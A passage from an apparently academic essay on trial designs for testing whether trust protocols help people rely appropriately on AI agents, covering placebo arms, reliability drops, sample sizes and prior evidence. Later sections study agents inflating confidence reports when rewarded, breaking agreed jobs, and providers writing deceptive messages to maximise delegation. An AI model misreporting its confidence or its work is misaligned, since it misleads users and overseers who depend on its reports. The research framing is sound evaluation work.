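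*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer, and cites evidence that AI advice can sway moral judgements even when it is inconsistent. Without a correct answer, hits, false alarms and an ideal decision-maker's score are undefined. Evaluators can still run a narrower test by giving similar groups opposite advice on the same question and comparing how often each group follows it. If 80% of each group follows the advice, its content makes no difference to whether people accept it. If the rates differ, people may be rejecting advice that conflicts with opinions they already held, but the test doesn't show whether those opinions are sound.

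Like other large-world problems, these contain smaller questions whose answers people can check. Someone deciding whether to move her elderly father into a care home can check whether the AI described the home's fees correctly, but a good record on fees gives her little reason to let it decide whether he should move.

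## Testing whether a protocol works

A user may get better at rejecting wrong advice for reasons unrelated to the protocol, such as having had more practice or the agent's mistakes becoming easier to spot. To isolate the protocol's effect, researchers need to randomly assign people to different versions of it and include tasks on which the agent gives wrong advice.

### Four arms and a placebo

An adequate trial needs at least four groups, or arms. The first uses the full protocol. The second works with the agent without a protocol but gets the same practice, so comparing the two rules out the explanation that users simply improve with experience. The third, a placebo arm, receives messages at the same moments as the first, but with nothing useful in them. If the full protocol beats the placebo, the gain didn't come from expecting help, spending longer on each task or being reminded that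 agents make mistakes. The fourth gets the full protocol minus one component, which shows whether that component contributed anything. In the simulated chemical spill, by contrast, removing the trust protocol removed all its components at once.

The placebo arm matters because empty messages can raise trust. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people using a nutrition recommender either no explanation, a real one or one that conveyed no information. They concluded that empty explanations may produce trust similar to that from real ones, though 30 people are too few to establish that the two are equal. Warning participants does not remove such effects. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people performed better and faster with a fake AI system even after researchers told them to expect poor performance.

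A placebo can also fail as a control if its messages seem implausible. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A real protocol would seem effective compared with a placebo like that, so researchers should first check that people outside the study find both sets of messages equally plausible.

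| Component | Full protocol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Capability statement | Success count and known failures for this kind of task | A true statement of the same length that "results vary by task" |
| Confidence report | The agent's corrected estimate for this task | The same numbers, dealt out to tasks at random |
| Promise | Deadline, test of completion and receipt for the scheduled job | The deadline, already in the user's request |
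| Outcome record | Past tasks, with whether each succeeded | Past tasks, without their results |

Randomly shuffling the reported probabilities across tasks keeps their average accurate but removes any information about which tasks are more likely to succeed. In the opening example, the user who delegated only the 60 tasks reported at 90% earned 720. With the shuffled reports, she still delegates 60 tasks, but they succeed only at the agent's overall rate of 74%, and she earns 624. Counting delegated tasks would show no difference between the two arms.

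The agent's work should be identical in every arm. A scheduled job makes an agent more reliable, but that is a different benefit from better-placed trust. Researchers can record the agent's work once and replay it to every participant. Replays don't suit components in which the person instructs the agent, so those need a live agent and a separate measure of its performance in each arm.

### An unannounced drop in reliability

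Calibrated trust has to fall when trustworthiness falls. According to Benk and Sokol, researchers typically test appropriate trust by changing a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. In some experiments, researchers tell participants how good the system is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a study of lie detection, some participants learned that the AI had identified the right person in one of five sets. In a driving simulation reviewed by Mehrotra and colleagues, a lemon scent signalled that the car had become less reliable, and a lavender scent signalled that it had become more reliable. These designs test whether people respond to a correct announcement, but a user whose agent gets worse after a silent update has to notice the change without being told.

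Suppose an agent succeeds on 85% of its first 40 tasks and on 50% of those that follow. Someone who delegates only when she expects a success rate of at least 70% should stop delegating after the drop. If she counts every past result equally, her estimate is 83% before the drop and takes another 28 tasks to fall to 70%. The trial should record how many tasks people in each arm delegate after the drop, and a useful protocol should reduce that number.

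Researchers should run two versions of the drop in the agent's success rate. In the first, the agent's confidence reports fall too, so people with the full protocol have an easy advantage. In the second, the agent keeps reporting 85% confidence, as an agent that sincerely overestimates itself would. Those reports may reassure people into delegating for longer than they would without a protocol. A trial without the second version could miss the most serious way a protocol can fail.

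Some participants should see no drop in the AI's reliability, and the drop should come at different times for the others. Otherwise researchers might mistake ordinary fatigue or disappointment for a response to the drop. In Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion study, trust ratings drifted downwards over the 15 cases, although the trend was no longer significant once the analysis included which introduction people had received. Reliability should also recover for some participants, because a protocol that only made people more wary would pass a test in which reliability never rose.

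### What would count as success

The invented results below show how a protocol could succeed or merely raise confidence.

| | No protocol | Placebo | Full protocol, if it works | Full protocol, if it only raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Right advice followed | 60% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Wrong advice followed | 30% | 38% | 20% | 38% |
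| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Tasks delegated before the drop | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks delegated soon after the drop | 52% | 62% | 35% | 62% |

The placebo and the working protocol raise trust and the use of correct advice by the same amount (last two columns). Only the working protocol also reduces the use of wrong advice, raises sensitivity, and gets people to rely less on the agent soon after it gets worse. It has to do these things better than both the placebo and no protocol. Even then, higher sensitivity doesn't help someone who spends more time on the messages than she saves.

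A protocol doesn't necessarily work just because people follow less wrong advice, since they could achieve that by rejecting all advice. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording has reduced people's confidence and their acceptance of answers without improving accuracy. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the AI contradicts the person's first answer with wrong advice 18 times and with right advice 28 times. If she follows 10 percentage points less of the wrong advice, she gains 1.8 right answers, but following 6.4 percentage points less of the right advice would cancel that gain.

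Researchers should therefore register in advance how large a drop in the use of correct advice they will accept, along with the main outcomes and the rules for excluding participants, because someone who chose among the six rows after seeing the results could usually find one that had improved.

### Stakes, time and participants

A trial can measure trust as defined here only if participants have something to lose. Mehrotra and colleagues found some element of risk in 78% of the user studies they reviewed, but it was usually simulated. About 46% used points and 22% used bonuses tied to performance. Only one study involved an inherently dangerous task, taking apart vehicle batteries. A trial could give participants money at the start and deduct some whenever a task they delegated failed. Some will lose money after following placebo messages, so everyone should know before consenting that their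 messages may be uninformative.

The participants should also resemble the people who will use the protocol. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies relied on laypeople, and that nearly half used tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Expert programmers may gain little from a warning they would have guessed, or a great deal from a test log that novices can't read. Randomising experts and novices separately would ensure that every arm has both. Running several sessions over a few weeks would show whether people keep reading the messages after the novelty wears off.

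Researchers also have to count the time people spend on the protocol. In the opening example, informative reports are worth 80 units more than delegating everything over 100 tasks, or 0.8 units per task. Doing a task oneself takes 4 units of effort. If 4 units represent 20 minutes, then 0.8 units represent 4 minutes, so the protocol is better than delegating everything only if reading and answering its messages takes less than 4 minutes per task.

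User ratings are a poor test of whether a protocol works. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a tool for literature reviews that people rated highly for usability. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. The paper also cites evidence that cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they can use an AI's answer, reduces overreliance but gets lower ratings for usefulness. A company that chose a protocol by its user ratings might therefore reject one that reduces overreliance.

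Logs should also record what people check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less. If a protocol raises trust and people stop opening the sources, their answers may look just as good until the agent's reliability drops.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose people without the protocol follow 30% of wrong advice, and researchers want to detect a fall to 20%. They accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A standard approximation for the number of independent observations in each arm is

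n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. Call it 300. Ten answers from one person are not ten independent observations, though, because someone who follows one piece of bad advice is more likely to follow the next. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, the required number of observations rises by a factor of

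1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8.

That makes 840 observations per arm, or 84 people with ten cases each. A correlation of 0.4 would raise the number of people to 138. Adding cases per person helps only a little. At a correlation of 0.2, doubling them to 20 lowers the number of people per arm from 84 to 72, and no number of cases would bring it below 60.

Other aims of the trial need many more people. The table assumes ten relevant cases per person and a correlation of 0.2 throughout.

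| What the trial should establish | Observations per arm if independent | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed falls from 30% to 20% | 300 | 84 |
| The same, allowing for three comparisons between arms | 400 | 112 |
| Removing one component loses half the benefit (20% rises to 25%) | 1,090 | 305 |
| Right advice followed, at 70%, falls by less than 5 points | 1,320 | 370 |

The comparison that tests the effect of removing a component is therefore the most likely to be inconclusive. A sensible plan would first compare the full protocol with no protocol and with the placebo, and run the larger comparison with a component removed only if the full protocol works. Both stages need extra recruits to allow for people who leave between sessions. If one in five drops out, 84 completed records require 105 recruits.

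The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants. A study of that size with four arms would have about 77 people in each, slightly too few even for the first row.

Dependence between results also matters when researchers pool experiments, since one experiment often produces several results from the same people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of human–AI collaboration that updates automatically, groups results by experiment for this reason. Treating each result as independent evidence would make the pooled estimate look more certain than it is.

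### The evidence so far

Mehrotra and colleagues' systematic review covers 65 papers from 2012 to June 2022. Most of the papers that tested transparency, such as explanations or confidence scores, reported that people's trust was better placed. But this often did not improve how well people and AI performed together. In one experiment, for example, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, yet people working with the AI still did worse than the AI alone. Only five papers mentioned that trust is hard to judge when a system's performance changes.

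Raees and Papangelis reviewed studies of reliance on AI published since 2018. Seven found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five found a negative effect and six found no explicit effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions are in the positive group, while showing the AI's uncertainty is among the methods with no explicit effect. These counts are hard to use as a score for interventions because the negative group includes task difficulty, which is not an aid, and because small and large studies count equally. Raees and Papangelis also report that most studies treat reliance as fixed, so the studies provide little evidence about whether people adjust over time.

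Newer trials with language models have had mixed results. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), written analyses from a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance when they predicted incomes or reoffending. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) had better results with explanations that depended on the user's current trust. People with low trust saw arguments for the AI's advice, and people who rated their trust above 8 out of 10 saw arguments against it. Inappropriate reliance fell and accuracy rose in almost all settings. It would be useful to compare those arguments with empty messages sent at the same moments, since an interruption alone may make people reconsider.

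*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes two larger experiments. One compared three interventions among 400 people: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. These interventions generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. The other experiment, which was preregistered, examined three features of a model's answers separately. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and visible inconsistencies in wrong explanations were associated with less overreliance. This result favours protocol components that help people check answers over those that only sound complete.

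Ventura and colleagues' preregistered study comes closest to the standard set out here, but it lasted one session of about 34 minutes, had no placebo and asked participants for ratings instead of decisions. The stakes were also low, since the tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn an extra £1.50. Ding and colleagues built their chatbot as a testbed and didn't design it to test the causal effect of any intervention. Cohen and colleagues' revised study compared single forms of support for an answer, so it can't show how the parts of a protocol work together.

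We found no trial from 2025 or 2026 that meets the standard or that compares a multi-part protocol for a language-model agent with a placebo. According to *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of such agents as daily assistants, it is still unclear how users trust and rely on them. The evidence therefore supports some components in some settings, but does not show whether a complete protocol would do better than its best component alone.

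### Testing the agent's side

Researchers can test whether an agent keeps its promises by giving it a reason to abandon a job it has agreed to do, such as a cheaper task or a new instruction to save money. They should score the outcome from the software's logs, leaving out promises waived by someone entitled to waive them. They also need to count needless refusals, as Tang and colleagues did. If an agent keeps all 300 promises in a test of unrelated jobs, its true rate of breaking them is probably below 1%. Three hundred runs of the same script would not justify that conclusion. Mixing the tests into routine work makes them harder for an agent to recognise.

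The best way to test confidence reports is to ask the agent the same questions with and without a reward for being chosen, as Arghal and colleagues did.

 

A third version adds the protocol's audits or penalties. In the experiment, the prospect of a fee roughly halved how well the model's confidence reports separated right answers from wrong ones, so a protocol that works should restore most of that separation. Lower average confidence would not be enough, since an agent could subtract ten points from every report without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

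Testers should also compare what an agent reports with what it does. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found that fabricated evidence makes language-model agents "commit to the unknowable", as its subtitle puts it. A trial could plant a forged test log and record whether the agent acts on it. The paper also sets a good example by releasing its preregistration, analysis scripts and every raw model output, so others can recompute its figures without paying to run the models again.

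Testing the agent's trust in people requires a separate test in which a person becomes less reliable. For example, a scripted colleague might carry out nine in ten of the checks they promise at first, and later only five in ten. An agent with calibrated trust should start asking for firmer arrangements after the drop, and stop asking once the colleague becomes reliable again.

### When a provider copies the form

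A provider could adopt every message type in a protocol and fill the messages with whatever claims bring in the most work. As in the example of the agent that claimed to have checked every task carefully, the user would delegate all 100 tasks instead of 60 and earn less, while the provider collected two thirds more in fees. A company that tested the protocol by measuring use would conclude the false messages were an improvement.

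Users may not notice when a false message replaces an honest one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people who saw explanations in isolation rated those that misrepresented a model's reasoning as no less trustworthy than genuine ones. Most users see one provider's messages at a time, so a test that places honest and false messages side by side would overstate users' ability to tell them apart. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that explain themselves can persuade people more than honest ones do.

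Even warnings can serve a provider's interests. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers that an AI's information might be wrong did not substantially reduce trust, and some participants took them as a sign of honesty. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can similarly increase trust even when the sources give weak support.

Imitation doesn't always succeed. Persuasive cues such as urgency and appeals to authority did not raise trust in the disclaimer study, possibly because its highly educated participants recognised them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), no type of explanation led people to trust a very inaccurate classifier. A false protocol is probably most dangerous when the agent is fairly good, because the agent then fails rarely enough for people to blame bad luck.

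A trial can measure this risk by adding an arm in which the provider's messages are written to maximise delegation. Half the people in that arm would see only those messages, and the other half would also see an outcome record kept by independent software. If an agent reports 90% and succeeds 74% of the time, about 30 to 40 recorded results should usually be enough to show the difference. If people with the independent record delegate as much after 50 results as they did at the start, the record needs a clearer display or an automatic warning. If people without it never notice the difference, a provider shouldn't be allowed to advertise the protocol unless someone else keeps the record.
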